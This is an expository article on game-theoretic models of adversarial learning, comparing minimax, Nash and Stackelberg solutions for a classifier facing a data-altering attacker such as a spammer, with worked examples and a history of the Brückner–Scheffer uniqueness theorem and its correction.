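# Stackelberg and Nash prediction games between a learner and an adversary who generates the data

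## The players, their costs and three kinds of solution

A prediction game is a mathematical model of a contest between someone who builds a predictive model and someone who can change the data it will be used on. The standard example is a spam filter. An email provider collects messages, labels each one as spam or legitimate, and trains a filter on them. Spammers then rewrite their messages to get past it. Most machine learning methods rest on the assumption that a model will be used on data with the same probability distribution as its training data. That assumption fails here because spammers change their messages in response to the filter, after the provider has collected the training data.

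*Prediction Games* (Brückner, 2012) lists examples other than spam, such as credit card fraud, where thieves vary the amounts and shops to avoid setting off an alert, and intrusion into computer networks. It also lists the choice of drugs, where a model that predicts which therapy will work influences which drugs doctors prescribe, and viruses become resistant to those drugs.

The learner chooses the model, and the attacker changes the data. The early papers call the attacker the "data generator." They treat all email senders, including honest ones, as this one player, on the grounds that senders do not compete with one another and all want their mail delivered.

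Real contests of this kind go on for years, but Brückner treats them as a series of separate one-round games because neither side can sacrifice a round for a later advantage. A spammer rents a network of hijacked computers for one campaign and wants to profit from that campaign. An email provider cannot let spam through today to learn something useful for next month. Both sides do remember earlier rounds, and the provider can add last month's altered messages to this month's training data.

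### What each player pays

A filter works on a list of numbers x that represents a message, such as how often each dictionary word occurs in it. The space of all such lists is the feature space. The learner chooses weights w, one for each feature, and the filter computes the score w·x by multiplying each feature by its weight and adding the results. It classifies the message as spam if the score is positive and as legitimate if the score is negative. The attacker replaces x with an altered list x̂ before it reaches the filter.

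Now take n training messages x₁ to xₙ with labels y₁ to yₙ, each of them +1 for spam or −1 for legitimate mail. In slightly lighter notation, Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, give the two players these costs:

Learner: J_L(w, x̂) = Σᵢ cᵢ ℓ_L(w·x̂ᵢ, yᵢ) + ρ_L Ω_L(w)

Attacker: J_A(w, x̂) = Σᵢ dᵢ ℓ_A(w·x̂ᵢ, yᵢ) + ρ_A Ω_A(x, x̂)

The first term in each line is a weighted sum of losses, which are numbers that grow as the score moves away from what the player wants. The factors cᵢ and dᵢ are positive, add up to one for each player, and express how much each message matters. For a provider, losing a customer's legitimate mail can be disastrous for business, while a missed spam message uses some processing and storage. The attacker's factors can be quite different, since a blocked message hurts some senders more than others.

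The second term in the learner's cost is the regulariser, a penalty on large weights. Brückner and Scheffer use half the squared length of w, so Ω_L(w) = ½‖w‖². The second term in the attacker's cost is the modification cost. They use half the squared distance between xᵢ and x̂ᵢ in feature space, averaged over the messages. This term represents the damage that disguise does to the message. For example, a spammer who rewrites an advertisement until no filter recognises it may also make it unrecognisable to customers. When the term's weight, ρ_A, is large, the attacker changes the messages very little.

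The sample x̂ is the old training data, rewritten the way the attacker would rewrite it. The costs that matter to both players depend on the distribution of future mail, which nobody knows, so the altered sample serves as an estimate. That is one reason the learner needs a regulariser, since weights that fit the altered sample too closely will do badly on later messages.

Much of the theory depends on the shape of these functions. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points of its graph never runs below the graph. Every local minimum of a convex function is also a global one, so a downhill search cannot get stuck at a worse local minimum. A strongly convex function curves upward everywhere by at least a fixed amount, and so has at most one minimum. Squared distance is strongly convex, so adding it to a convex attacker's loss leaves exactly one best response in an unrestricted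 feature space, that is, one altered sample that minimises the attacker's cost for the given w.

With a convex loss, J_L is convex in w for fixed x̂, and J_A is convex in x̂ for fixed w. In general, though, neither cost is jointly convex in w and x̂, because the score w·x̂ is a product of the two players' choices. This product causes much of the difficulty of prediction games.

### Minimax, Nash and Stackelberg solutions

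Both costs depend on both choices, so the best w depends on what one assumes the attacker will do. Three such assumptions have shaped the field.

A learner that assumes the worst can use the minimax solution, which is the w that minimises the largest value J_L(w, x̂) can take over all the x̂ that the attacker may choose. The learner has to specify only the set of allowed changes, not the attacker's cost function. This is the right approach to a zero-sum game, in which one player's loss is exactly the other's gain. Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, object that the games of interest are often not zero-sum. A fraudster wants to make money from stolen account details, while an email provider wants to catch spam with almost no false alarms. These aims conflict but are not exact opposites, and a learner that treats them as opposites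 prepares for a more destructive attacker than the real one.

The alternative is to assume that the attacker pursues its own interest. The solution then depends on the order of moves. If both players choose at once, the natural solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair (w*, x̂*) in which w* minimises J_L(w, x̂*) over all w, and x̂* minimises J_A(w*, x̂) over all x̂. Each choice is a best response to the other, so neither player gains by changing alone. Brückner gives outgoing mail filtering as an example. A sender who ignores the filter soon loses the account and has little chance to react, while other providers soon block the server of a provider that lets spam out.

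Playing a Nash equilibrium makes sense for the learner only if there is exactly one equilibrium and the attacker plays its part in it without having seen the filter beforehand. Brückner and Scheffer warn that if any of these conditions fails, playing Nash may be a bad choice for the learner.

If the learner moves first and the attacker sees the result, the game is a Stackelberg game, named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in 1934 described a firm that moves before its rivals. The learner is the leader and the attacker is the follower. One solves the game backwards, by finding the attacker's best response x̂(w) to every possible w and then the w that minimises J_L(w, x̂(w)). That w and the attacker's response to it form a Stackelberg equilibrium. Finding the equilibrium is a bilevel program, an optimisation problem with a second one among its constraints, which is hard to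 solve in general.

If the attacker has several equally good replies, the definition must also specify which one the learner plans for. Brückner and Scheffer use the pessimistic convention, in which the learner plans for the one that is worst for the learner. Brückner's thesis of the following year uses the optimistic convention, in which the attacker picks the one that is best for the learner. The two conventions agree when the attacker has a single best reply.

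The Stackelberg model fits a filter that a security firm ships to its customers' computers well, since a spammer can study one release until the next appears. For a filter that runs on the provider's own servers, the model overstates what the spammer knows. Email providers do not publish full descriptions of their defences, so Brückner and colleagues call the assumption of a fully informed attacker "usually a pessimistic approximation of reality". A spammer can still send test messages and see which arrive, and so often knows less than the Stackelberg model assumes but more than the Nash model does.

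The attacker could also move first. Brückner and Scheffer set this case aside, because an attacker who reveals the changes in advance leaves the learner with an ordinary training problem on the changed data. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) treats the Stackelberg game in which the learner moves first as one instance of performative prediction, the study of models whose release changes the data they are supposed to predict. The leader's move corresponds to the model's weights, and the follower's best response corresponds to the rule by which those weights shape the later data.

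### One input, worked in full

The three solutions differ even in the smallest games. The least-squares version of the game is the easiest to calculate with. *Optimal Learning from Verified Training Data* (Bishop, Tran-Thanh and Gerding, 2020) introduced it for people who supply data and want particular predictions for their data, but who don't want to wreck the model. *Low-Complexity Algorithm for Stackelberg Prediction Games with Global Optimality* (Wei, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same game. Each input x has a true value y and a value z that the attacker wants the model to predict. The learner's loss is the squared error (w·x̂ − y)², with no regulariser. The attacker's loss is (w·x̂ − z)² + γ‖x̂ − x‖², where γ is the weight of the penalty for changing x to x̂.

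Let there be one input with one feature, x = 1. The learner wants the prediction w·x̂ to be 1 and the attacker wants it to be 0. The costs are then

Learner: (w·x̂ − 1)²

Attacker: (w·x̂)² + γ(x̂ − 1)²

Start with the attacker. For a fixed w, the derivative of its cost with respect to x̂ is 2w²x̂ + 2γ(x̂ − 1). Setting this to zero gives the best response

x̂ = γ/(γ + w²).

The larger the weight, the further the attacker pushes the input towards 0. The resulting prediction is γw/(γ + w²). Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021) give the general form of this reply in *Fast Algorithms for Stackelberg Prediction Game with Least Squares Loss*. The prediction after the attack is a weighted average of the prediction on the original input, w·x, and the attacker's target, z, with coefficients proportional to γ and ‖w‖² respectively. Larger model weights therefore move the prediction closer to z.

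A learner who ignores the attacker trains on x = 1, chooses w = 1, and expects no loss. If γ = 1, the attacker halves the input, so the prediction drops to 0.5 and the loss is 0.25.

Suppose next that the players choose at once. For a fixed x̂ other than zero, the learner's best response is w = 1/x̂, which brings the loss to zero. In a Nash equilibrium both responses hold together, so w = (γ + w²)/γ, or

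w² − γw + γ = 0.

This equation has real solutions only if γ² ≥ 4γ, which means γ ≥ 4 because γ is positive by definition. There is no Nash equilibrium when γ is below 4, one when γ = 4 (at w = 2), and two when γ is above 4.

Without an equilibrium, the players' replies to each other never settle. Suppose γ = 1, the learner starts with w = 1, and each player in turn makes the correct reply to the other's last move. The attacker replies with x̂ = 1/2, the learner with w = 2, the attacker with x̂ = 1/5, the learner with w = 5, and the attacker with x̂ = 1/26. The weights run 1, 2, 5, 26, 677 and grow without bound. As x̂ shrinks, the learner's loss becomes flatter as a function of w, so nothing stops the weight from growing.

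At γ = 4.5 there are two equilibria, w = 1.5 with x̂ = 2/3 and w = 3 with x̂ = 1/3. In both, the prediction is exactly 1 and the learner's loss is zero. The problem here is that the players choose without seeing each other's move, so they may aim for different equilibria. The table gives each player's cost for all four combinations of w and x̂.

| | Attacker plays x̂ = 2/3 | Attacker plays x̂ = 1/3 |
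|---|---|---|
| Learner plays w = 1.5 | learner 0, attacker 1.5 | learner 0.25, attacker 2.25 |
| Learner plays w = 3 | learner 1, attacker 4.5 | learner 0, attacker 3 |

If the learner aims at the equilibrium with w = 3 while the attacker aims at the one with w = 1.5, the prediction is 2 and the learner's loss is 1. In the opposite mismatch, the prediction is 0.5 and the learner's loss is 0.25. The attacker's loss is also higher than it would have been with the right reply. In larger games, such a mismatch can make either player's loss arbitrarily large, as Brückner and colleagues point out. They therefore make uniqueness a condition for playing a Nash strategy, which makes their theorem on when the equilibrium is unique important to the method.

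The Stackelberg solution has neither problem. The learner knows that the prediction will be γw/(γ + w²) and chooses w to bring it as near to 1 as possible. The prediction peaks at √γ/2, when w = √γ. At γ = 1 the learner therefore commits to w = 1, the attacker answers with x̂ = 1/2, and the loss is 0.25. This is the lowest loss any commitment can achieve, and the game has no Nash equilibrium. The naive learner happens to choose the same weight. At γ = 0.25 the Stackelberg learner lowers the weight to 0.5 and loses about 0.56, while the naive w = 1 would lose 0.64.

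Once the attacker has moved to x̂ = 1/2, the learner could bring its loss to zero by switching to w = 2, but commitment prevents this. If the learner were free to switch, the attacker would anticipate it and the chase would begin again. Commitment also helps at γ = 4.5, where both w = 1.5 and w = 3 give the learner a loss of zero. The learner can pick either, because the attacker sees the choice and replies to that one.

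One might try to rescue the Nash equilibrium at γ = 1 by limiting the players' choices. Brückner and colleagues prove that at least one equilibrium exists if the losses are convex, the regulariser and the modification cost are strongly convex, and each player chooses from a set that is convex, closed and bounded. Brückner gives the intuition for two players who each choose a single number. The possible pairs of choices form a box. One player's best responses form an unbroken curve from the left edge to the right, and the other's form an unbroken curve from bottom to top, so the two curves must cross.

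In the one-input game, confining w to the range from −10 to 10 is enough to ensure that a Nash equilibrium exists. At w = 10 the attacker plays x̂ = 1/101. The learner's best response would be w = 101, but the limit keeps it at 10. This equilibrium is a poor one for the learner, because the prediction is about 0.1 and the loss about 0.81, while committing to w = 1 would give a loss of only 0.25. Widening the range makes the equilibrium worse, with a loss of about 0.98 when the limit is 100. The existence proof is correct, but it doesn't show whether the equilibrium is worth playing.

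A regulariser is a better remedy than a limit on w. Adding 0.25w² to the learner's cost (ρ_L = 0.5 in the general notation) makes the learner's best response w = x̂/(x̂² + 0.25), which never exceeds 1 however small x̂ gets. At γ = 1 the game then has exactly one Nash equilibrium, w = 1 with x̂ = 1/2, without any limit on w. The prediction loss is 0.25, the same as under commitment.

The remaining solution, minimax, makes sense in this game only if x̂ is limited. If x̂ can be any number, every w except 0 exposes the learner to unlimited loss, so the learner sets w = 0, ignores the input, and accepts a loss of 1. If x̂ must lie between 0.5 and 1, the minimax weight is w = 4/3, with a worst-case loss of 1/9 at both ends of the range. But an attacker who wants a prediction of 0 would never leave the input at x̂ = 1. At γ = 1, a learner who knows the attacker's goal can choose w = 2. The attacker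 then lowers x̂ to 0.5, the prediction is exactly 1, and the loss is zero. This pair is both a Nash and a Stackelberg equilibrium of the restricted game. Against the same attacker, the minimax learner also faces x̂ = 0.5 but loses 1/9, because it guards against x̂ = 1, which this attacker has no reason to choose.

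## One-round replies and worst-case learning, 2002–2010

In the earliest game models of spam filtering, researchers either computed an attack and the filter's single reply to it, or prepared the learner for the most damaging attack within some limit. Neither approach involved solving for the equilibria described above. Toward 2010, a few researchers did solve for equilibria, but in games where the attacker moved first.

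### The cheapest disguise and the filter's reply

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) starts from a naive Bayes spam filter, which counts how often each word occurs in old spam and in old legitimate mail, and treats the words as independent evidence. The filter gives each word a log-odds score, which is positive if the word is typical of spam and negative if it is typical of legitimate mail. It adds up the scores and blocks the message if the sum exceeds a threshold. The gap is the amount by which the sum exceeds the threshold.

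The attacker knows all of this. Each change to the message has a cost and lowers the sum by a known amount, so the attacker looks for the set of changes that closes the gap at the lowest total cost. Suppose the gap is 3, and adding "syntax" lowers the sum by 2, "seminar" by 1.5 and "lecture" by 1. If each added word costs 1, the attacker can add "syntax" and "seminar" for a total cost of 2. When all words cost the same, the attacker can add the most effective ones first. When costs differ, the problem is NP-hard, like packing a knapsack, but Dalvi and colleagues round the log-odds to whole numbers and then find the best set by dynamic programming. The attacker goes ahead only if the changes cost less than the gain from getting the message through. In their experiments the gain is 20 and a word costs 1, which allows about 20 changes.

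Then the learner replies. To judge an incoming message x̂, it needs the probability that a spammer would send x̂, and old spam no longer supplies this directly. The learner therefore adds up the old probabilities of all the messages that the attacker would turn into x̂:

P_A(x̂ | spam) = Σ P(x | spam), summed over every x that the attacker sends as x̂.

The sum includes x̂ itself if the attacker would leave it alone. The rest of the filter stays the same.

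This changes the filter's decisions in two ways. A message that falls just below the old threshold because of a few scholarly words becomes suspicious, since many disguised spam messages end up there. A message that the old filter would have blocked now passes as legitimate if a spammer could easily have disguised it, because a spammer would not have sent it in that form.

On a collection of 481 spam and 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list, the plain filter missed 94 spam messages and blocked 2 legitimate ones. The penalty for blocking a legitimate message was ten times that for missing spam. Once the attacker added words, the plain filter missed all 481 spam messages, while the revised filter missed 93 and blocked no legitimate mail. When the attacker could only swap words for synonyms, the revision cut the misses from 408 to 164. These are large gains, but the simulated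 attacker did exactly what the learner assumed it would, which included acting as if the learner did not know about the attack.

The result is not an equilibrium, because the revised filter is based on the assumption that no spammer would send the original message undisguised. A spammer who learns about the filter can send exactly that message, which will get through, and save the cost of the disguise. The learner would then do better with the old filter, but the spammer would respond by returning to the old disguise.

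Dalvi and colleagues found a related cycle when they ran the game for many rounds. In each round the attacker fitted a new naive Bayes model to the filter's latest decisions and picked the words that looked most legitimate. Those words then filled the spam and stopped looking legitimate, so the attacker dropped them, and a round later they looked legitimate again. The filter's performance kept alternating between two levels, though it beat plain naive Bayes in every round.

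They left equilibria aside for practical reasons. With n yes-or-no features there are 2ⁿ possible messages and 2 to the power 2ⁿ possible filters, too many for any general method of finding a Nash equilibrium. They proved that one always exists if every change either costs one unit or is impossible, but computing it requires the exact probability of every message. They also thought it highly unrealistic to expect opponents to play optimally. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, criticised the assumption that the attacker knows the filter perfectly, and studied how an attacker could learn enough about a linear filter to evade it.

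### Guarding against the worst distribution

A learner can avoid guessing what the attacker believes by preparing for the worst case. The minimax probability machine does this for whole distributions. In *A Robust Minimax Approach to Classification*, Lanckriet, El Ghaoui and colleagues (2002) assume that the learner knows only the mean and covariance matrix of each class, where the covariance matrix describes how widely the features vary and how they vary together. The learner seeks the linear boundary with the smallest worst-case error over all pairs of class distributions with those means and covariances.

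The solution rests on an old inequality. If a class mean lies κ standard deviations from the boundary, on the correct side, then at most a fraction 1/(1 + κ²) of the class can fall on the wrong side, whatever the shape of the distribution. Two standard deviations guarantee an error of at most 20%, whereas a bell curve would give about 2%. The learner therefore makes κ as large as possible for both classes at once. With means μ₁ and μ₂ and covariance matrices Σ₁ and Σ₂, it maximises

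κ = w·(μ₁ − μ₂) / (√(wᵀΣ₁w) + √(wᵀΣ₂w)).

This becomes a convex problem that takes about as much work to solve as training a support vector machine, the standard linear classifier of the time.

*Minimax Probability Machine*, the conference version by Lanckriet, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, reports tests in which the guarantee held but was loose. On breast cancer data, the linear version guaranteed 84.4% accuracy and achieved 97.2%. On diabetes data, it guaranteed only 31.2%, below the 50% expected from random guessing, and achieved 73.8%. The learner must also estimate the means and covariances from data, and the guarantee assumes that they stay fixed. A spammer who adds the same ten words to every message shifts the mean, so the guarantee no longer applies.

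### Deleted features, and why the problem stays convex

Other worst-case models let the attacker change each input separately. In *Nightmare at Test Time* (2006), Globerson and Roweis let the attacker zero out up to K features of each input, as when a spammer stops using a telltale word. The learner uses the hinge loss, [1 − y w·x]₊, where [·]₊ replaces negative values with zero. This loss is zero when the score w·x has the same sign as the label y and a size of at least 1, and otherwise grows linearly as y w·x falls.

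Let αⱼ be 1 if the attacker deletes feature j and 0 if not. The worst loss on one input is then

h(w) = max over α of [1 − y Σⱼ wⱼxⱼ(1 − αⱼ)]₊, with exactly K of the αⱼ equal to 1.

This maximum is easy to find. Feature j contributes y wⱼxⱼ towards the right answer, so the attacker deletes the K features with the largest contributions. If s(w) is the sum of those K contributions, then

h(w) = [1 − y w·x + s(w)]₊.

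Suppose four features contribute 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and −0.2. They add up to 1.6, so the loss is zero. An attacker who may delete one feature removes the 0.9, which leaves 0.7 and a loss of 0.3. If the same total were spread evenly, at 0.4 per feature, one deletion would leave 1.2 and the loss would still be zero. A learner that minimizes its worst-case loss therefore tends to spread its weight over many features.

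The learner minimises ½‖w‖² + C Σᵢ hᵢ(w), where the constant C sets the weight of the losses relative to the regulariser ½‖w‖². This objective is convex even though w and α multiply each other, which generally spoils convexity in prediction games. For any fixed pattern of deletions, the score is linear in w, so its hinge loss is convex. At each w, hᵢ is the largest of these losses, and the largest of several convex functions is also convex. Between any two values of w, each function lies on or below the straight line joining its endpoints, and that line lies on or below the corresponding line for hᵢ, so hᵢ also lies on or below its own line. Adding ½‖w‖² makes the whole objective strongly convex, with exactly one minimum.

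The argument works only because the attacker maximises the learner's loss. If the attacker minimises a different objective, the learner's loss after the attack is no longer a maximum over attacks and may not be convex.

A computer still needs a form of the problem without the inner maximum. Globerson and Roweis get one by duality, which replaces a maximum with an equal minimum:

s(w) = min over z and v of Kz + Σⱼ vⱼ, with vⱼ ≥ 0 and z + vⱼ ≥ y wⱼxⱼ.

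Here z is a cut-off and vⱼ is the amount by which the jth contribution exceeds it. In the example with K = 2, a cut-off of 0.6 gives 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, and adding the excess of 0.3 gives 1.5, the sum of the two largest contributions. Both players' problems are now minimisations, and the learner can solve them together as one quadratic program. This program is large because it has a variable for every feature of every training input. Dekel and Shamir (2008), in *Learning to Classify with Missing and Corrupted Features*, instead solve an approximation by linear programming.

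Globerson and Roweis trained their classifier on 50 emails and removed words from the test messages. On a public spam collection, the classifier made fewer errors than a support vector machine, even with no words removed. On one author's own mail, it did better with up to 20 words removed. With more removed, neither method did better than always guessing the more common class. These tests show that the classifier tolerates missing words, but they did not include a spammer who reacted to it.

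*Convex Learning with Invariances* (Teo, Globerson and colleagues, 2007) extends the method from deletions to any set of changes that preserves the true label, such as writing "V1agra" for "Viagra" or slightly rotating a picture of a digit. The convexity argument still holds because it does not depend on the changes being deletions. The learner needs only a procedure that finds the worst change for a given w.

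Their spam version lets the attacker multiply up to K word counts by factors between a lower and an upper limit, and sorting the contributions is enough to find the worst choice. On 7,500 test emails, an ordinary support vector machine classified 74.8% correctly, the deletion model 81.7%, and the scaling model 83.7%. The best scaling model allowed ten counts to shrink by half or grow eightfold. Because multiplying a count of zero leaves it at zero, this model does not cover a spammer who adds words that the message lacked, which is the attack that defeated naive Bayes in 2004. The adversarial support vector machines of 2012 use the same worst-case construction with other limits on the attack.

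### For and against the worst case

The worst-case loss is an upper bound on the learner's loss on the altered training data, whatever the attacker's goal, provided the attack stays within the permitted set. In *Dataset Shift* (2008), a collection edited by Quiñonero Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, Globerson, Teo, Smola and Roweis concede that real spammers may not know the filter and so are weaker than the attacker in the model. But they argue that the classifier is robust to any strategy, and that avoiding heavy reliance on single features is useful even without an attacker, for instance when a few pixels of a camera fail.

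The learner must still decide what the attacker can do. The bound on worst-case loss holds only for attacks in the permitted set, but an overly large set makes the classifier too conservative. Globerson and colleagues choose K, the maximum number of features the attacker can delete, by testing which value works best on held-out data.

The earlier objection, that real attackers want profit rather than the learner's greatest loss, also applies to the deletion model. The model's attacker deletes words from legitimate mail to get it blocked, which earns a spammer nothing. It can also delete the words that best identify spam without penalty, even if those words name the product for sale. Dalvi and colleagues had avoided both problems by letting the attacker change only spam and penalizing each change.

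Teo and colleagues' method can answer part of this objection, because its set of permitted changes may depend on the label and so can exempt legitimate mail. It can also give less weight to errors on badly distorted inputs. But this weighting describes the learner's priorities and does not make the attacker weigh profit against the cost of disguise. The objection seems right for spam and fraud, and these problems need a model in which the attacker has its own cost function.

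### Attackers who move first

Kantarcıoğlu, Xi and Clifton (2010), in *Classifier evaluation and attribute selection against active adversaries*, give the attacker its own profit function and solve for a Stackelberg equilibrium, but with the attacker as leader. The attacker picks a transformation T of the bad items, the learner sees the result and trains the best classifier against it, and the attacker earns a profit on every bad item that still gets through. An equilibrium is a T that maximises this profit, given that the learner will retrain. The profit usually has no formula, so they estimate it from random samples and search for the best T by simulated annealing, a random search that sometimes accepts a worse candidate to avoid getting stuck.

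In the simplest example from Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues, one measurement averages 5 for good items and 1 for bad ones. Without an attack, the best classifier errs on about 0.2% of items. The attacker may multiply the bad values by some factor, and earns 1 for each undetected bad item, minus a penalty for each unit its value has moved. With no penalty, even the best retrained classifier lets many bad items through. Once the penalty reaches about 0.2 per unit, the attacker's equilibrium profit is close to zero. Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues use such calculations to decide which measurements are worth collecting, because one that separates the classes well before an attack may be useless after the attacker adapts.

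Liu and Chawla also had the attacker move first in a 2009 model. In *Mining Adversarial Patterns via Regularized Loss Minimization* (2010), they solved a Stackelberg game with convex losses and found that the resulting classifiers were more robust to further changes in the data.

Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues defend having the adversary move first because a filter is already running before the game begins, and its owner retunes it after noticing a change in the data. This fairly describes a provider who can retrain faster than spammers can adapt. Brückner and Scheffer object that an attacker who discloses the changes before the learner commits contradicts the idea of an adversarial problem.

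In the one-input game from the previous section, the attacker does better by waiting when γ = 1. If it waits for the learner to commit to w = 1, its cost is 0.5. If it moves first, the learner restores the prediction to 1 after any change short of setting the input to zero, and the attacker's cost is at least 1. When γ = 4.5, the attacker does better by moving first and promising to leave the input alone, which gives it a cost of 1, compared with at least 1.5 if it waits. But the promise is not credible, because once the learner has settled on w = 1, the attacker can cut its cost to about 0.82 by changing the input.

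## Simultaneous play and the unique Nash equilibrium, 2009–2012

The models in the previous section either let one player move first or gave the attacker the exact opposite of the learner's objective. In *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games* (2009), Brückner and Scheffer dropped both restrictions. They gave the learner and the attacker separate cost functions, had them choose at the same time, and looked for conditions under which the game has exactly one Nash equilibrium. Their main theorem was wrong, and a corrected version with stronger conditions followed in 2012.

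A unique equilibrium keeps the players from aiming for different equilibria. But a Nash strategy makes sense only if each player also knows both cost functions and both sets of allowed choices, and expects the other to minimise its own cost. An attacker who gives up profit to hurt the learner can make the Nash model perform worse than the minimax model.

### The theorem of 2009 and its flaw

The 2009 theorem had four conditions. Each player chooses from a set that is convex, closed and bounded. The regulariser and the modification cost are strictly convex. Both losses are convex and twice differentiable in the score. For each label, one player's loss rises with the score while the other's falls. Brückner and Scheffer concluded that the game then has exactly one Nash equilibrium, however weak the regulariser and the modification cost are.

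Brückner and Scheffer's proof used a matrix M of second derivatives of the two cost functions. An older theorem guarantees a single equilibrium if M is positive definite everywhere, meaning that zᵀMz is positive for every nonzero vector z. They split M into parts and calculated the eigenvalues of each part, which are the factors by which it stretches vectors that it keeps on the same line. They found no negative eigenvalues and concluded that M was positive definite.

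That reasoning works for symmetric matrices, but this matrix is generally not symmetric. One entry describes how the learner's slope changes when the attacker moves, while its mirror image describes how the attacker's slope changes when the learner moves, and the players have different costs. Christian Kanzow, a mathematician at the University of Würzburg, found the error in 2010, as Brückner and colleagues recount in a preprint of the following year. Two small matrices show what goes wrong (a semicolon separates the rows):

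A = (1, 4; 0, 1)  B = (1, 0; 4, 1)  A + B = (2, 4; 4, 2)

A and B have only the eigenvalue 1, but A + B has the eigenvalues 6 and −2. So the sum of two matrices whose eigenvalues all have positive real parts can have an eigenvalue with a negative real part. A is also not positive definite, despite its positive eigenvalues, since z = (1, −1) gives zᵀAz = −2.

The theorem itself is also false, as a game with one spam message and one feature shows. Let x = 4.5, and let both players choose numbers between −10 and 10. The learner pays log(1 + e^(−w·x̂)) + 0.005w², and the attacker pays log(1 + e^(w·x̂)) + 0.5(x̂ − 4.5)². This game meets all four conditions. Setting each player's derivative to zero gives

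0.01w = x̂/(1 + e^(w·x̂)) and 4.5 − x̂ = w/(1 + e^(−w·x̂)).

These equations have three solutions. All three are Nash equilibria, because each player's cost is strictly convex in that player's own choice.

| w | x̂ | Score w·x̂ | Learner's cost | Attacker's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.26 | 0.27 | 1.41 | 0.36 | 10.58 |
| 4.07 | 0.67 | 2.74 | 0.15 | 10.13 |
| 1.87 | 2.64 | 4.94 | 0.02 | 6.68 |

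If the learner gives the feature a large weight, the attacker has a reason to shrink the feature, and the learner then has a reason to keep the weight large. Similarly, if the weight is small, the attacker has a reason to disguise the feature only mildly, and the learner then has a reason to keep the weight small. Both players prefer the equilibrium with the small weight, but a player who expects the other to aim for the one with the large weight has to play that one too.

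Another result in the 2009 paper does not depend on the faulty step. It covers attackers whose loss is exactly the negative of the learner's, with any modification cost. The game is still not zero-sum, because each player also pays a penalty that the other does not. But neither player can influence the other's penalty, so adding or subtracting it leaves all best responses unchanged. The game therefore has the same equilibria as a zero-sum game with the joint cost

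J₀(w, x̂) = learner's losses + regulariser − modification cost.

If there is a unique Nash equilibrium, its w is the minimax solution for J₀, and the learner can find it by gradient descent. At each step the learner computes the most damaging x̂ for the current w, then holds x̂ fixed and takes a gradient step on w. Uniqueness is not guaranteed here, because the attacker's loss is concave and the penalty for modifying the data may not curve enough to offset this.

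### Existence and Rosen's condition

Kanzow joined Brückner and Scheffer to repair the theorem. They started from the existence result described earlier, which requires convex losses, strongly convex penalties, and convex, closed and bounded choice sets. For the uniqueness proof, they also required the losses and penalties to have continuous second derivatives.

Brückner and colleagues regard these as mild technical conditions. The usual regularisers meet them, and a smoothed hinge loss can replace the ordinary one, which has a kink. Convexity is harder to satisfy when features can only be 0 or 1, such as whether a word occurs in a message. The model then has to let the attacker use values in between, which no real email can have. They expect this to make the learner more defensive than necessary, though still less defensive than a worst-case model would make it.

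For uniqueness they turned to a general theorem about games with any number of players, which Rosen (1965), in *Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games*, proved for players who maximise payoffs. For players who minimise costs, it works as follows. Let u stand for all the choices together, here w and x̂. Let g(u) be the list of the players' slopes, meaning the derivative of J_L with respect to w followed by the derivative of J_A with respect to x̂. This list is called the pseudo-gradient, because it combines slopes of different cost functions. The game has at most one equilibrium if

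(g(u) − g(v))·(u − v) > 0 for every two different combinations u and v.

The proof assumes that there are two different equilibria, u and v. At u, neither player can lower its cost by moving a little towards v, so g(u)·(v − u) ≥ 0. Likewise, g(v)·(u − v) ≥ 0. Adding the two inequalities gives (g(u) − g(v))·(u − v) ≤ 0, which contradicts the condition.

Nobody can check every pair of combinations, but it is sufficient for the derivative of the pseudo-gradient, called the pseudo-Jacobian, to be positive definite at every allowed combination of choices, a condition that involves only one combination at a time. Brückner and Scheffer had tried to handle this matrix in 2009.

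Rosen's method also lets each player's slopes be multiplied by a fixed positive number without moving the equilibria. Brückner and colleagues treat the attacker as n players, one for each message, who all have the cost function J_A. They then multiply the learner's slopes by 1 and those for message i by cᵢ/dᵢ, the ratio of the learner's cost factor for that message to the attacker's. This removes the asymmetry that unequal cost factors create.

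### Three matrices and three assumptions

Brückner and colleagues split the pseudo-Jacobian into three matrices and find an assumption that controls each one. The case of one message with one feature contains most of the argument. Let both cost factors be 1, and let the regulariser and the modification cost be ½w² and ½(x̂ − x)². Write ℓ′ and ℓ″ for the first and second derivatives of a loss with respect to the score. The pseudo-Jacobian is then M₁ + M₂, where

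M₁ = (ℓ_L″x̂², ℓ_L″wx̂; ℓ_A″wx̂, ℓ_A″w²)

M₂ = (ρ_L, ℓ_L′; ℓ_A′, ρ_A).

The first matrix contains the curvature of the losses. For z = (z₁, z₂), multiplying out gives

zᵀM₁z = (x̂z₁ + wz₂)(ℓ_L″x̂z₁ + ℓ_A″wz₂).

If the two second derivatives are equal, this is ℓ″ times a square, so it is never negative for a convex loss. If they differ, and neither w nor x̂ is zero, some z makes the product negative. Brückner and colleagues therefore assume that the two losses have the same second derivative at every score, for both labels.

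The second matrix contains the penalty weights and the slopes of the losses. Here

zᵀM₂z = ρ_Lz₁² + (ℓ_L′ + ℓ_A′)z₁z₂ + ρ_Az₂²,

which is positive for every z other than zero exactly when ρ_Lρ_A exceeds the square of ½(ℓ_L′ + ℓ_A′). These slopes are off the diagonal because the score is a product of the two players' choices, and the penalties must be strong enough to outweigh them. With n messages and any number of features, the assumption becomes

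ρ_L ρ_A > τ² (Σᵢ cᵢdᵢ)/(λ_L λ_A).

Here ρ_L and ρ_A are the penalty weights, and cᵢ and dᵢ are the learner's and the attacker's cost factors, as before. λ_L is the smallest curvature of Ω_L in any direction, and λ_A is the same for Ω_A. τ is the largest value of ½|ℓ_L′ + ℓ_A′| over all allowed scores and both labels.

The third matrix contains any curvature the two penalties have beyond λ_L and λ_A. It is zero in the one-message case, because half a squared distance curves equally in every direction. In general, it causes no trouble if the two players' cost factors for each message are equal (cᵢ = dᵢ). If the factors differ, Brückner and colleagues require a modification cost whose slope for one message doesn't depend on changes to the others. Squared distance meets this requirement. A cost that is lower when spammers make the same change to a whole campaign would not, so it would need equal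 cost factors.

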